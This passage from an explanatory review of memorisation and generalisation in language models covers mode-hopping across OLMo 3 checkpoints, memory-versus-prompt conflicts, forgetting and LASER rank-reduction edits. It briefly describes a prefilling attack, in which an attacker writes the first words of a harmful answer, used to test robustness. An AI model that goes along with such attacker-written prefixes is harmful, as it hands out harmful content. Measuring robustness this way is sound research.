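Unstable training was another possible explanation. Large networks often train with steps big enough to bounce between the sides of a valley in the error surface, and a bounce might briefly spoil an ability. To test this, the researchers took a checkpoint, restored the state of its optimiser (the program that computes weight updates) and trained it for one more step on a random document. The answers barely changed, even with a very large step size. This shows that the behaviour doesn't come and go from one update to the next. It is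 weaker evidence about changes between checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart, because that gap would take 5,000 steps with batches of four million tokens, and many small changes can add up.

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints addresses the gap more directly. If the weights were moving around a good solution, their average should lie near it. Wen and colleagues averaged five consecutive checkpoints along the curve, which reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

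They also checked whether the collapse came from the way they scored answers. Accuracy counts an answer as wholly right or wrong, so a tiny change in probability can flip it. The swings remained when they plotted the difference between the two probabilities instead. This rules out tiny changes, but the underlying change could still be moderate. Before its final step, a language model gives each possible answer a score, and if the correct answer leads by $d$, then

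$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{tempting})}=e^{d}.$$

When the correct answer's logit is 2 higher than the tempting answer's, the correct answer is about seven times as probable, and when it is 2 lower, the odds are reversed. A shift of 4 in the difference between the logits is therefore enough to turn a mostly correct model into a mostly wrong one, even if the two mechanisms that contribute to them are both intact.

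### Stored associations and copied patterns

The most striking result in this work, the collapse on "answer+1", comes from a pattern in the prompt rather than from memorisation. The model needs to know how to count to produce 33, but it isn't recalling a training passage in which 68 − 62 equals 33. The same is true of the repeated-answer test. Induction heads, which copy earlier patterns, are a plausible source of such errors, and there is no obvious reason why erasing memorised text would fix them.

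The flipped labels, plausible claims and intuitive answers all involve associations from training. The link between smiles and praise appears in many reviews and is normally correct, so a model that has learned it has generalised by the definition used here. False beliefs such as "frogs are reptiles" come closest to noisy memorisation, but the published results don't show whether the models had stored that claim or treated it as plausible for other reasons.

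Factual questions show this more clearly. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models prompts that state a false fact, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask about it. They used 47,299 such prompts about capitals and five smaller sets on other topics. A model can only answer "Warsaw" from memory and "London" from the prompt. On average, the models gave the memorised capital in 30% of cases. Larger models did so more often, with a rank correlation between size and memorised answers of 0.48 for capitals and about 0.8 for four of the other topics. Part of that increase arose because the smallest models often didn't know the fact.

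The balance between memorised answers and answers that followed the prompt depended heavily on wording. In one 14-billion-parameter model, changing only the form of the question shifted the share of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. In Pythia 2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. In some other model families, the same insertion lowered it. The weights were identical in each comparison, so the model still contained the answer it gave less often. Mode-hopping may reflect the same sensitivity, with the weights changing slightly while the prompt stays fixed.

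Reasoning before answering can also make a model less likely to let memorised knowledge override the information it is given. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested language models on comparisons between familiar items, such as the populations of US states, after giving them relations that sometimes reversed the real order. When the models answered directly, they relied mainly on prior knowledge and did better when the given relations agreed with it. When they could reason first, their accuracy on the reversed cases rose. This is good evidence that stored knowledge can mask an ability, since the same weights can give the wrong answer directly and the right one after more computation.

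But the memorised answers in these experiments are true. "Warsaw" is the better answer about the world, although a model that outputs "London" has followed its instructions more closely. Weakening memory would make a model rely more on its prompt, including when the prompt is wrong.

It is also unclear whether memory and copying use separate parts of a network. The earlier study *Competition of Mechanisms* found attention heads that specialise in one or the other. Dotsinski and Thakur (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results but found much weaker specialisation in Llama 3.1 8B. The May post's strongest claim, that the modes are "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits", is therefore hard to accept without further evidence. Wen and colleagues did not identify such circuits, and in the paper version they refer only to different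 computations.

The correlations between datasets also count against a single switch between two modes. A checkpoint that followed swapped labels on one set of film reviews often failed to do so on another, and the correlation between two standard sets was only 0.43. Between sentiment and topic tasks, it was below 0.1. But scores on paraphrased versions of the same dataset rose and fell together. So a checkpoint seems vulnerable to particular surface cues, though larger models behaved more consistently across datasets.

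### Competition for capacity

Wen and colleagues attribute mode-hopping to limited capacity. Their explanation is similar to theories in which exceptions and rules share the same weights. A model learns shallow mechanisms early in training and more general ones later. It can't keep all of them strong, so they compete, and the text in each stretch of training influences which ones dominate.

The comparison of model sizes fits this account. Small models moved to the general behaviour slowly or never, while large ones reached it more often and hopped mainly on harder tasks. But large models also use more computation per token. When the paper version plotted the scores against total computation instead of tokens, the large models had no advantage. Nobody measured how much capacity either mechanism occupies, or tested whether the hopping stops when a model has enough capacity for both.

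A small experiment tested the role of the training data. The researchers knew during which parts of the original training run OLMo 3 32B had moved towards or away from correct answers on "answer+1". They used this to select one set of training text that seemed to encourage the pattern and another that seemed to encourage doing the sums. They then continued training an intermediate checkpoint on each set, and on a random sample for comparison. The model kept switching between the two behaviours when trained on the random sample, but with either selected set it settled into the behaviour that set was chosen to encourage.

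This is the best evidence that training text can control the balance. It is surprising because the original data were randomly shuffled. Two stretches of 20 billion tokens should contain nearly the same mixture, so either small differences must matter or the effect must depend on what the model has just read. The experiment used one checkpoint and one test, and the researchers used that test both to choose the data and to measure success, so it doesn't show that the selected text improved reasoning in general. They accordingly softened their claim from the data "decides" which mechanism wins, in the post, to it "may decide", in the paper.

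### Choosing a checkpoint

If some checkpoints generalise better than others, developers might do well to build on one of the better ones instead of the final one. Wen and colleagues gave the same further training to two OLMo 3 32B checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that had done consistently well on their tests and one from 4.9 trillion that had done consistently badly.

One form of further training used mathematics problems with worked reasoning. After this training, the earlier checkpoint did much better than the later one on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other form used 49,000 general examples and 1,000 about safety. After this training, the earlier checkpoint was much more robust to a prefilling attack, in which an attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final checkpoint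 and the one after mid-training, a later stage that uses more selective data, although those stages improved performance on tasks like the ones in the further training.

So the low-compute tests did predict which of the two checkpoints would do better after further training. But the main comparison involves only these two, and they may differ in other ways. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that longer pretraining can by itself make a model worse after fine-tuning. In their example, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model lost more than 2% on several benchmarks. Such a decline would also favour an earlier checkpoint, even if no memorised pattern hid an ability.

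Simpler ways of spotting a good checkpoint didn't work well. A common belief is that simpler solutions generalise better, so a measure of simplicity should predict which checkpoints do well. Wen and colleagues tried five such measures. One of them is the effective rank of the activations,

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Bigr),\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ describe how much the activations vary in each direction. If they vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others, the effective rank is 10. If nearly all the variation lies in one direction, it is close to 1. By the usual belief, a lower rank should go with better generalisation.

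For each measure, the researchers picked the layer with the strongest correlation. In the paper version, the average correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but random numbers reached 0.4 by the same procedure, because with so many layers, one will correlate by chance. Effective rank correlated positively with generalisation at some layers and negatively at others, and checkpoints that generalised well could have a high or a low rank at the same layer. The post presents this as falsifying the belief about simplicity. That goes too far, because the measures describe a whole layer that serves thousands of tasks, and the mechanism for one task could be simple even if the layer is not. Still, developers can't yet use these measures to find checkpoints in which a general ability has prevailed over memorised patterns.

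### Suppressed or relearned?

The quick recovery on "answer+1" suggests masking. A model seems unlikely to forget subtraction and relearn it within 40 billion tokens, and the smooth scores on ordinary mathematical problems suggest that arithmetic survived. But 20 billion tokens contain a lot of arithmetic, and the model may have lost something narrower, such as the tendency to calculate when the previous answers form a sequence. Wen and colleagues did not look for the correct answer inside the collapsed checkpoint. They also do not report whether it could solve the same subtractions with the earlier sums in a random order, which would be easy to check.

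Research on forgetting offers stronger tests. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the old material and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, or to 96% when they did the retraining at the end of the new training. Since the retraining didn't contain the tested facts, the model must have kept them.

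Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied a case that looks even more like mode-hopping. Recall of old facts collapsed when a model began to learn new ones and then partly returned, although training never repeated the old facts. They explain this with a small model of memory in which every fact has a key,

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i.$$

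The direction $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ is particular to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. Because of the common part, learning a new fact also moves the internal states of the old ones. To a good approximation, each old state $h_a$ moves at the rate

$$\dot h_a=-\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient over the new facts. The right-hand side doesn't depend on the particular old fact, so all the old states shift together. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, the shift pushes every prediction towards that part. The old answers lose, but what distinguishes one old fact from another is still there. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, its normalisation layer, which keeps the overall size of the activations fixed, causes training to undo much of the shift.

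Researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts, then removed the largest component of the change in each weight matrix. This largely restored recall of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. When the new facts were about real products, recall of the old facts never recovered during training, but the edit still restored most of the lost facts. An ability can therefore be present but hidden even if it never returns on its own, so its return during training is not the decisive evidence that it was hidden.

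These experiments concern facts and fine-tuning, and the shift towards the new answers is not a memorised example. But researchers could apply the same edit to mode-hopping, because the OLMo 3 checkpoints are public. They could remove the largest component of the change between 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens and test whether this restores the correct subtractions while a random edit does not. Suppression is the more likely explanation for "answer+1", but there will be no direct evidence for it from inside the model until someone runs this or a similar test.

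### Familiar facts usually help

Prompts in which memory conflicts with the task can only show the harm that memory does. To find its overall effect, researchers need ordinary questions that a model can answer both with and without familiar facts. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) built such a test from the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, with 12 questions on each. They made ten versions of each article, replacing the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones. Rules keep events in order and ensure that parts still add up to totals, so the reasoning stays the same. For example, one question is how many years passed between the liberation of Velanthor, an invented country, in 1938 and the founding of its government in 1949.

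If memorised facts mainly got in the way of reasoning, the models should do better without them. All nine did worse:

| Model | Accuracy, real articles | Accuracy, invented versions | Wrong answers that repeat the real fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 1.0% |
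| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 3.2% |

The last column covers reasoning questions only. Accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points on those whose answers change with the invented details, and the drop was statistically significant for every model. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points, for the Instruct version of OLMo 3 7B on questions that need inference but no arithmetic or dates.

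The last column tests what Tighidet and colleagues call the strong parametric shortcut hypothesis, that models skip the reasoning and recall a stored answer. A model that did this would often give the real date or name when asked about an invented version. Across all nine models, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions matched the real fact. The unfamiliar names may have given the models nothing to recall, so the researchers also ran a version that kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate in the four models tested this way was still about 2% to 3%. Familiarity seems to help with the intermediate steps, for example by making it easier to keep track of who did what, rather than supplying the final answer.

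The results show some signs of interference. Of the invented questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly, 2.1% had a real counterpart that it got wrong, while 5.5% of the real questions it answered correctly had an invented counterpart that it got wrong. Masking may explain some of the cases in the first group, though chance alone would produce a few. Accuracy was also usually lowest when at least half, but not all, of the details were invented, so that memory conflicted with the text. Claude scored 91.9% with 80% of the details replaced and 92.3% with all of them replaced. That 0.4-point recovery may be noise, and it is small compared with the 3.4 points lost without familiar facts.

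More reasoning didn't remove the advantage of real articles. The Think version of OLMo 3 7B, which reasons before it answers, beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real articles and by 12.6 points on those about invented articles. Reasoning may help a model overcome a misleading memory, as in the experiment with reversed populations, but it may not make up for the lack of a useful one.

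Memory may not account for the whole drop, because invented names are also unusual strings that may be harder for a model to follow. Unusual names can't explain everything, since Qwen3.5 35B lost 4.5 points on questions with unchanged answers when only the numbers and dates in the documents had changed. But those documents combine familiar names with false figures, so this loss could come from interference. There was also no clear link between how often a document's names occur in the training data of OLMo 3 7B Think and how much accuracy the model lost on that document, although one might expect a link if repeated exposure built up the advantage.

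Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, reached a similar result with a different design. They created two matching collections of more than 6,000 documents, one with real entities and one with the entities renamed, so that Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. Models did better with the real names at answering questions that combine several documents and at navigating from page to page. Giving them the relevant documents reduced the gap but didn't close it.

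The advantage of real entities depends on the type of reasoning. *DERELAB* (2026) compared real entities with made-up words in logical puzzles. On puzzles about general rules with exceptions, most of the seven models changed by less than 5 percentage points, in no consistent direction. On puzzles about properties inherited through a branching hierarchy, all seven did better with real entities. If an edit erased the facts behind that advantage, the model would have to reason about real names like France as it now reasons about made-up ones like Velanthor, which would make it worse at most of the tasks tested so far.

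## Can removing the small components of weight matrices improve answers?

One can test directly whether stored associations hide better answers by removing part of a model's weights and asking it the same questions again. One of the simplest such edits deletes the small components of a single weight matrix. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) made this edit to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and raised its accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.1% to 24.0% without further training.

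### Splitting a matrix into components

A weight matrix is a grid of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge 0.$$

Each component measures how far the input points in the direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds that multiple of $u_i$ to the output. The $v_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $u_i$. The rank of the matrix is the number of components with a singular value above zero. Rank reduction keeps the $r$ largest components and deletes the rest. No other matrix of rank $r$ or less is closer to the original, by the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem.

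Take a matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.9\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the outputs are scores for two possible answers, the second answer scores higher. Removing the smaller component changes the output to (0.6, 0), so the first answer scores higher. If the first answer is right, the removal has corrected an error. But the second answer now scores 0 for every input, so the removal also causes errors wherever the right answer depended on that component. For example, the input (0.1, 0.9) used to give (0.3, 0.9) and now gives (0.3, 0).

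A small component can therefore decide an answer when the input points mostly in its direction. Small components may also hold exceptions, because a pattern that many training examples share pushes the weights the same way repeatedly and builds a large component, while a quirk of a few examples does not. Liu and Lu's frequency filter relied on a similar idea, but rank reduction doesn't require knowing the form of the rule, so researchers can try it on a pretrained language model.

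### LASER

Sharma and colleagues call their method LASER, for layer-selective rank reduction. Each edit is defined by the layer, the matrix within that layer, and the share of the maximum rank to keep. Each transformer block has four attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices to choose from, one that takes in the feed-forward layer's input and one that produces its output.

They first tried all six kinds of weight matrix in GPT-J on CounterFact, a set of facts written as sentences to complete. Cutting attention matrices made little difference, even when very few components remained. Cutting feed-forward matrices made the answers worse in the early layers but improved them from about layer 20 of 28, especially when they cut the input matrix. After that, they searched only the feed-forward matrices.

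For each model and task, the best edit was chosen using 20% of the examples, and its accuracy was measured on the other 80%. For GPT-J on CounterFact, the best edit kept about 40 of the 4,096 components (1%) in the last layer's input matrix. The table shows accuracy before and after the best edit for each task.

| Task | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (complete a fact) | 13.1% → 24.0% | 35.6% → 37.6% |
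| WikidataQA (complete a fact) | 51.8% → 65.9% | 59.5% → 62.0% |
| HotPotQA (questions with longer answers) | 19.6% → 19.5% | 16.5% → 17.2% |
| FEVER (is a claim true or false?) | 50.2% → 56.2% | 59.3% → 64.5% |
| TruthfulQA (is an answer true or false?) | 54.9% → 55.6% | 50.5% → 56.2% |
| Biographies (male or female?) | 70.9% → 97.5% | 75.5% → 88.4% |
| Biographies (which of eight professions?) | 75.6% → 82.1% | 85.0% → 86.7% |
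| Epistemic reasoning (does one sentence follow from another?) | 37.1% → 38.3% | 44.8% → 63.4% |

The largest gain was 26.6 percentage points, for GPT-J on identifying the gender of people in short biographies. GPT-J gained nothing on HotPotQA. RoBERTa, a smaller and older model, gained up to 8 points, but nothing on TruthfulQA.

No single edited model achieves all these scores, because the settings are chosen separately for each task. GPT-J did best with components removed from layer 27 for CounterFact, layer 18 for professions and layer 14 for gender, counting from zero. The models are also several generations old. RoBERTa dates from 2019, GPT-J from 2021 and Llama 2 from 2023.

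Two further results on CounterFact are hard to dismiss as luck. As more components were removed, GPT-J kept answering the questions it had already got right and gained new ones, until the cut became extreme. And among questions that GPT-J already answered correctly before the edit, the share for which it gave the right answer to every rewording rose by about 24.8 percentage points. The search for the best setting can't have supplied the facts either, because choosing from a thousand settings conveys only about ten bits of information, far too little to hold the answers to thousands of questions. The answers must have been recoverable from the remaining weights. But ten bits are enough to find an edit that happens to favour the more common label in a true-or-false task.

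Part of the benefit may come from weakening a late layer in any of several ways, rather than from removing the small components specifically. Setting the smallest individual weights of the same matrices to zero helped about as much as reducing their rank on CounterFact. Deleting the whole matrix could also work better than keeping it intact, though not as well as reducing its rank.

The edit made GPT-J slightly worse at ordinary text prediction, raising its perplexity on the Pile from 4.8 to 5.0. Sharma and colleagues did not measure recitation, so their results don't show whether LASER removes memorised passages. Other researchers have since used rank reduction as a baseline for removing such passages.

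### Which facts come back

GPT-J's training data, the Pile, is public, so Sharma and colleagues could count how many of its documents mention both the subject of a CounterFact question and its answer. They sorted the questions into three groups: fewer than 50 such documents, 50 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. The edit helped most on questions with fewer than 50.

They then reversed the edit to see what the deleted components contribute. They kept only the small components of the matrix and put the questions that LASER had corrected to GPT-J again. For "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of", the large components alone lead to "Dutch", which is right. The small ones lead to "French", and the full matrix to "the". Other questions show the same pattern:

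| Sentence to complete | Large components only | Small components only |
|---|---|---|
| The original language of *Hussar Ballad* is | Russian | Portuguese |
| Emmanuelle Devos's profession is a | Actor | Teacher |
| Mike Holmgren plays in the position of | Quarterback | Goalkeeper |
| Kharkiv is a twin city of | Warsaw | The |

The small components thus gave either a wrong answer of the right type or a very common word. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the two parts of the matrix often favour different answers, and that combining them produces a generic word as a kind of average. Suppose the large components gave scores of 3 to "Dutch", 0 to "French" and 2 to "the", and the small ones gave 0, 2.5 and 2. Then "the" would come second in both parts but first in the total, with 4 against 3 for "Dutch" and 2.5 for "French". In the real model an activation function follows the input matrix,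 so the contributions don't simply add up, but a similar effect could occur.

Answering "French" when asked for a Dutch speaker's language looks like noisy memorisation, and removing the small components brings out the right answer. This is therefore one of the closest things to masking in a pretrained model. But the researchers looked only at questions that the edit had corrected, where the small components were bound to look harmful. They also describe their observation that the wrong answers were plausible as anecdotal.

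The frequency result also makes LASER a strange case of suppressing memorisation, because the facts it brings out are mostly rare, and under Feldman's theory rare facts are the ones a model has to memorise. The edit gives access to weakly stored knowledge rather than a rule that works without stored facts.

### Common words against context

The frequent answer "the" suggests another explanation, which Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) worked out in detail in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is a natural continuation. A model can learn this from the last word alone, since "the" often follows "to". If an earlier sentence mentioned Mary, her name may be a better continuation, but the model has to use the earlier text to predict it. Chen et al. call the first kind of prediction a distributional association and the second in-context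 reasoning. They argue that feed-forward layers mainly learn distributional associations and attention mainly learns in-context reasoning, so truncating a feed-forward matrix makes the model rely relatively more on context.

They tested this on a small two-block transformer trained on sequences of characters. One character, say q, is the trigger. For each sequence, they draw a target character at random, say k. Whenever q appears, the next character is k half the time and a fixed noise symbol, say #, the other half. Every sequence ends in q, and the model has to predict the next character. The model can predict the target only from the context, because the target changes from sequence to sequence, while # is always the same.

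The trained model gave # a probability of about 50%, which matches its training data. Deleting the second feed-forward layer raised the target's probability to about 98%, while deleting the first instead made the model predict # most of the time. In the intact model, attention in the second block focused on places where the target followed q and ignored those where # did. The intact model therefore already contained the context-based answer, but the second feed-forward layer overrode it half the time.

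The proof concerns a simpler network, with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward layer whose weights all start at zero. At the start, each of the $N$ ordinary characters and the noise symbol has a predicted probability of $1/(N+1)$. Training raises a symbol's score in proportion to how much more often it is the right answer than the model predicts. If $\alpha$ is the share of noise, the feed-forward layer, which sees the trigger at the last position, receives these average pushes:

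$$\text{noise symbol: }\ \alpha-\frac{1}{N+1},\qquad \text{each other symbol: }\ \frac{1-\alpha}{N}-\frac{1}{N+1}.$$

With 65 characters and half noise, as in the experiment, the first is 0.485 and the second −0.007. The feed-forward layer therefore learns "q is followed by #" almost at once. Attention starts by averaging over the whole sequence, so its signal for the noise symbol is about $N$ times weaker and needs far more examples to stand out from chance variation. A second theorem shows that once the feed-forward layer accounts for the noise, the next update makes attention favour positions just after the trigger, and among those, the target over the noise symbol.

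These theorems describe the first few updates of a simplified network. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that one of their calculations of how attention learns to avoid the noise symbol would give the opposite result if that symbol were more common than the others. This is a problem for the comparison with real text, where "the" is more common than almost any other word.

A third theorem ties noise to small components directly. It covers a network without feed-forward layers, where a single matrix has to store both kinds of association. Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, and the right output is the same letter, but 31% of training answers are the noise symbol. For input A, a trained matrix might give scores of 4.4 to A, −8 to B and 3.6 to noise, which correspond to probabilities of 69%, almost 0% and 31%. The scores for input B mirror these. SVD splits the matrix into two components:

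- The larger has a singular value of 12.4. It adds 6.2 to the right letter and subtracts 6.2 from the wrong one.
- The smaller has a singular value of 6.2. For either input, it adds 3.6 to noise and subtracts 1.8 from each letter.

Without the smaller component, the correct letter scores 6.2 higher than the noise symbol, which gives it a probability of 99.8%. According to the theorem, training with noise between 20% and 40% leads to such a matrix. The full matrix reproduces the noise rate, while the truncated one gives the correct answer with a probability approaching 100%, even though training never used clean data. This is an example of rank reduction revealing a rule that noise had obscured. It depends on the noise being the same for every input, so that one component can hold all of it. Random false labels, like those in the addition experiments, would not fit into one component.

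### From "the" to "Spain"

Pretrained models behave in a similar way. Given "Madrid is located in", Pythia 1B gave "the" a probability of 49.9% and "Spain" 7.9%. After Chen and colleagues cut the last feed-forward input matrix to 1.25% of its rank, "the" fell to 2.7% and "Spain" rose to 30.0%. On 100 sentences in which one named person gives something to another, such as John to Mary, a LASER edit of an intermediate checkpoint raised the ratio of the right name's probability to that of "the" from 2.3 to 12.3. Pythia also learned in the same order as the small transformer. It began to predict "the" after about 10 training steps, but gave the right name a higher probability than "the" only after about 2,000.

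"The" is not a memorised error, though. The unedited model went on to write "Madrid is located in the north of Spain", which misplaces the city but names the right country. The unedited model also predicted "Spain" when given the prompt "Madrid is located in the country of". For this question, the edit changed which words came first and did not uncover a lost fact.

The scoring of CounterFact may exaggerate GPT-J's gain. The model's first token had to be the answer, so "the" counted as wrong even if the right answer would have come next. Llama 2 could write up to ten tokens, and it gained 2.0 points, compared with GPT-J's 10.9. Scoring can't fully explain the gains, because GPT-J also gained 14.1 points on WikidataQA, where it had ten tokens.

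Common words explain the biography results less well, since the scoring there compares only "male" with "female". GPT-J's average error implies that it typically gave the right label a probability of about 2.1% before the edit and 1.5% after it. The right word became less likely even as accuracy rose to 97.5%, so in the corrected cases the wrong word's probability must have fallen further. Evidently the model could already get enough information from the biographies to tell the two apart, but a bias towards one label was hiding this.

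### Newer models on school mathematics

Chen and colleagues also tried LASER on newer models from 2024, using the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and varying the number of worked examples in the prompt. The edit kept 2% of the feed-forward output matrix in one late layer.

| Model | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 72.2% → 74.4% | 78.2% → 77.0% | 82.7% → 82.3% |
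| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% → 46.1% | 50.0% → 50.7% | 57.6% → 55.9% | 56.0% → 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6% → 73.6% | 74.7% → 75.6% | 78.5% → 77.7% | 79.7% → 77.0% |

Truncation raised all three models' scores when the prompt contained one or two examples, but lowered them when it contained four or eight. The standard test uses eight. With one example, truncation raised Phi-3's score by 10 points, but adding a second example instead would have raised it by 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation removes misleading word associations. It may also help in some of the same ways as extra examples, such as by showing the model how to set out an answer. If truncation had revealed a stronger ability to reason, we would expect some gain to remain when the prompt already made the task clear.

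### A cheaper search and a gain of 24.6 points

LASER's search is slow, because every setting needs its own test. For GPT-J, 28 layers, two matrices and nine degrees of reduction make 504 settings. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, cut the cost by estimating which matrices are worth testing. If $G$ is the gradient of the model's error with respect to a weight matrix, the effect of a slight increase in one singular value is

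$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\sigma_i}=u_i^{\top}G\,v_i.$$

One pass over 100 examples gives this number for every component. The researchers rank the matrices by the numbers for their twenty smallest components and test only the top few, again on 100 examples. They also divide each matrix into blocks of rows and reduce each block separately, in case different rows contain different kinds of noise.

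Sreeram and colleagues treat a negative value as a reason to delete a component, but in their formula as written, it means that enlarging the component would lower the error, which is a reason to keep it. Their program may use the opposite sign, or the ranking may work for some other reason. With undivided matrices, choosing by gradient gave GPT-J an average gain of 5.7 points over the unedited model, compared with 8.2 for the full search.

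The complete fast method did better, with an average gain of 9.2 points for about 1/52 of the computation. A full search with divided matrices had an average gain of 11.9 points. For RoBERTa, the fast method gained 2.9 points, slightly less than LASER's 3.3. Sreeram and colleagues did not test newer models. They believe 100 examples are enough because the edit adapts the model to the style of the prompts. That explanation fits the mathematics results better than it fits the idea that the edit recovers knowledge.

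The paper's headline gain of up to 24.6 points comes from GPT-J on epistemic reasoning, where LASER scored 38.3% and the new method 62.9%. The unedited model scored 37.1%, as did unedited RoBERTa, a very different model. The task has only two labels, and GPT-J's scores before and after the new edit add up to exactly 100%. The most likely explanation is that both unedited models always gave the same answer and the edit made GPT-J always give the other, which would raise its score without any reasoning.

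Some of the original LASER gains also look like the result of constant answers. Llama 2 rose to 63.4% on the same task, barely above what a constant answer would score. On TruthfulQA, it rose to 56.2%, the same score RoBERTa had before and after its edit. Constant answers can't explain the gains on CounterFact or WikidataQA, which have no fixed set of labels, or the 97.5% score on gender.

Compression research provides a clearer example of a score rising as a model gets worse. *LowRankArena* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that shrink a whole model by reducing the rank of its matrices. With one method, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.2% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ when it kept 80% of its parameters. Shao, Zhang and colleagues attribute that score to a strong bias towards one label. When the model kept only 60%, it scored 62.2%, although its perplexity on web text had risen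 from 17.7 to 51.8. Several other badly damaged models scored 37.8%, so always answering "no" probably scores 37.8% and always answering "yes" 62.2%.

### Cutting every matrix

Compression alters a model much more than LASER does. Storing $k$ components of an $m\times n$ matrix takes $k(m+n)$ numbers, while the original takes $mn$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, keeping 80% of the parameters leaves room for about 1,640 of the 4,096 components, so the other 60% must be deleted. The usual aim is to lose as little performance as possible, and an improvement would be surprising.

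Compressing a model with plain SVD can make it unusable. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) reports that the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had a perplexity of 19,438 when plain SVD cut it to 80% of its parameters. The intact model's perplexity is about 5.7. Each truncated matrix is the closest one of its rank to the original, but its outputs may not be close to the original's, and errors build up from layer to layer. A method that takes typical activations into account kept perplexity to 7.87.

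Newer models are noticeably damaged even with better methods. Shao and colleagues compared five methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The best overall lowered average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests from 71.6% to 59.0% when it kept 80% of the parameters. For Qwen3 8B, the best method overall lowered accuracy on the mathematics questions in MMLU from 72.9% to 46.0%. The damage also depends heavily on how the cuts are divided among layers. On Llama 3.1 70B, *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) reports a perplexity of 4.53 when a search is used to set how much to cut from each layer, and 7.94 when every layer is cut by the same share.

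Low-rank compression is especially damaging to factual recall. *Low-Rank Compression of Language Models via Differentiable Rank Selection* (2025) tested Llama 3 8B compressed to 90% of its parameters. With the method that preserved recall best, accuracy on open factual questions fell from 29.0% to 19.6%, while accuracy on everyday physical reasoning fell only from 79.7% to 77.7%. *Beyond Variance* (2026) likewise concludes that standard SVD compression preserves syntax but discards facts. LASER seemed to show the reverse, since deleting small components helped with rare facts. The results are compatible if small components hold useful facts in most of the network but mainly make common words more likely in a few matrices near the output.

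Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, explain why a small component need not be noise. Before training, the weights are random, and the singular values of a large random $m\times n$ matrix, with $m$ smaller than $n$, lie between

$$\tilde\sigma\left(1-\sqrt{m/n}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\tilde\sigma\left(1+\sqrt{m/n}\right),$$

where $\tilde\sigma$ sets the overall scale. If a feed-forward matrix is four times as wide as it is tall, the limits are 0.5 and 1.5 times that scale. A value far below 0.5 therefore means that training has shrunk the component, perhaps to make the layer ignore one direction of its input. In Pythia 410M, they deleted a tenth of the components at a time from all the feed-forward matrices of one kind. Deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting a tenth from the middle.

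The smallest components may matter even more after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues deleted them from BERT, an early language model, and found that accuracy on BoolQ hardly changed if they fine-tuned the model on it afterwards, but fell sharply if they had fine-tuned it first. They suggest that this is why LASER could help models that had not been fine-tuned, and warn that deleting these components might erase a finished assistant's safety training. The mathematics results give only weak support for such a difference. With eight examples, the edit lowered the score of the fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B by 2.7 points and that of the base version by 2.2, but it changed only one matrix, and nobody measured its effect on safety.

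## What is lost when weights used for recitation are removed?

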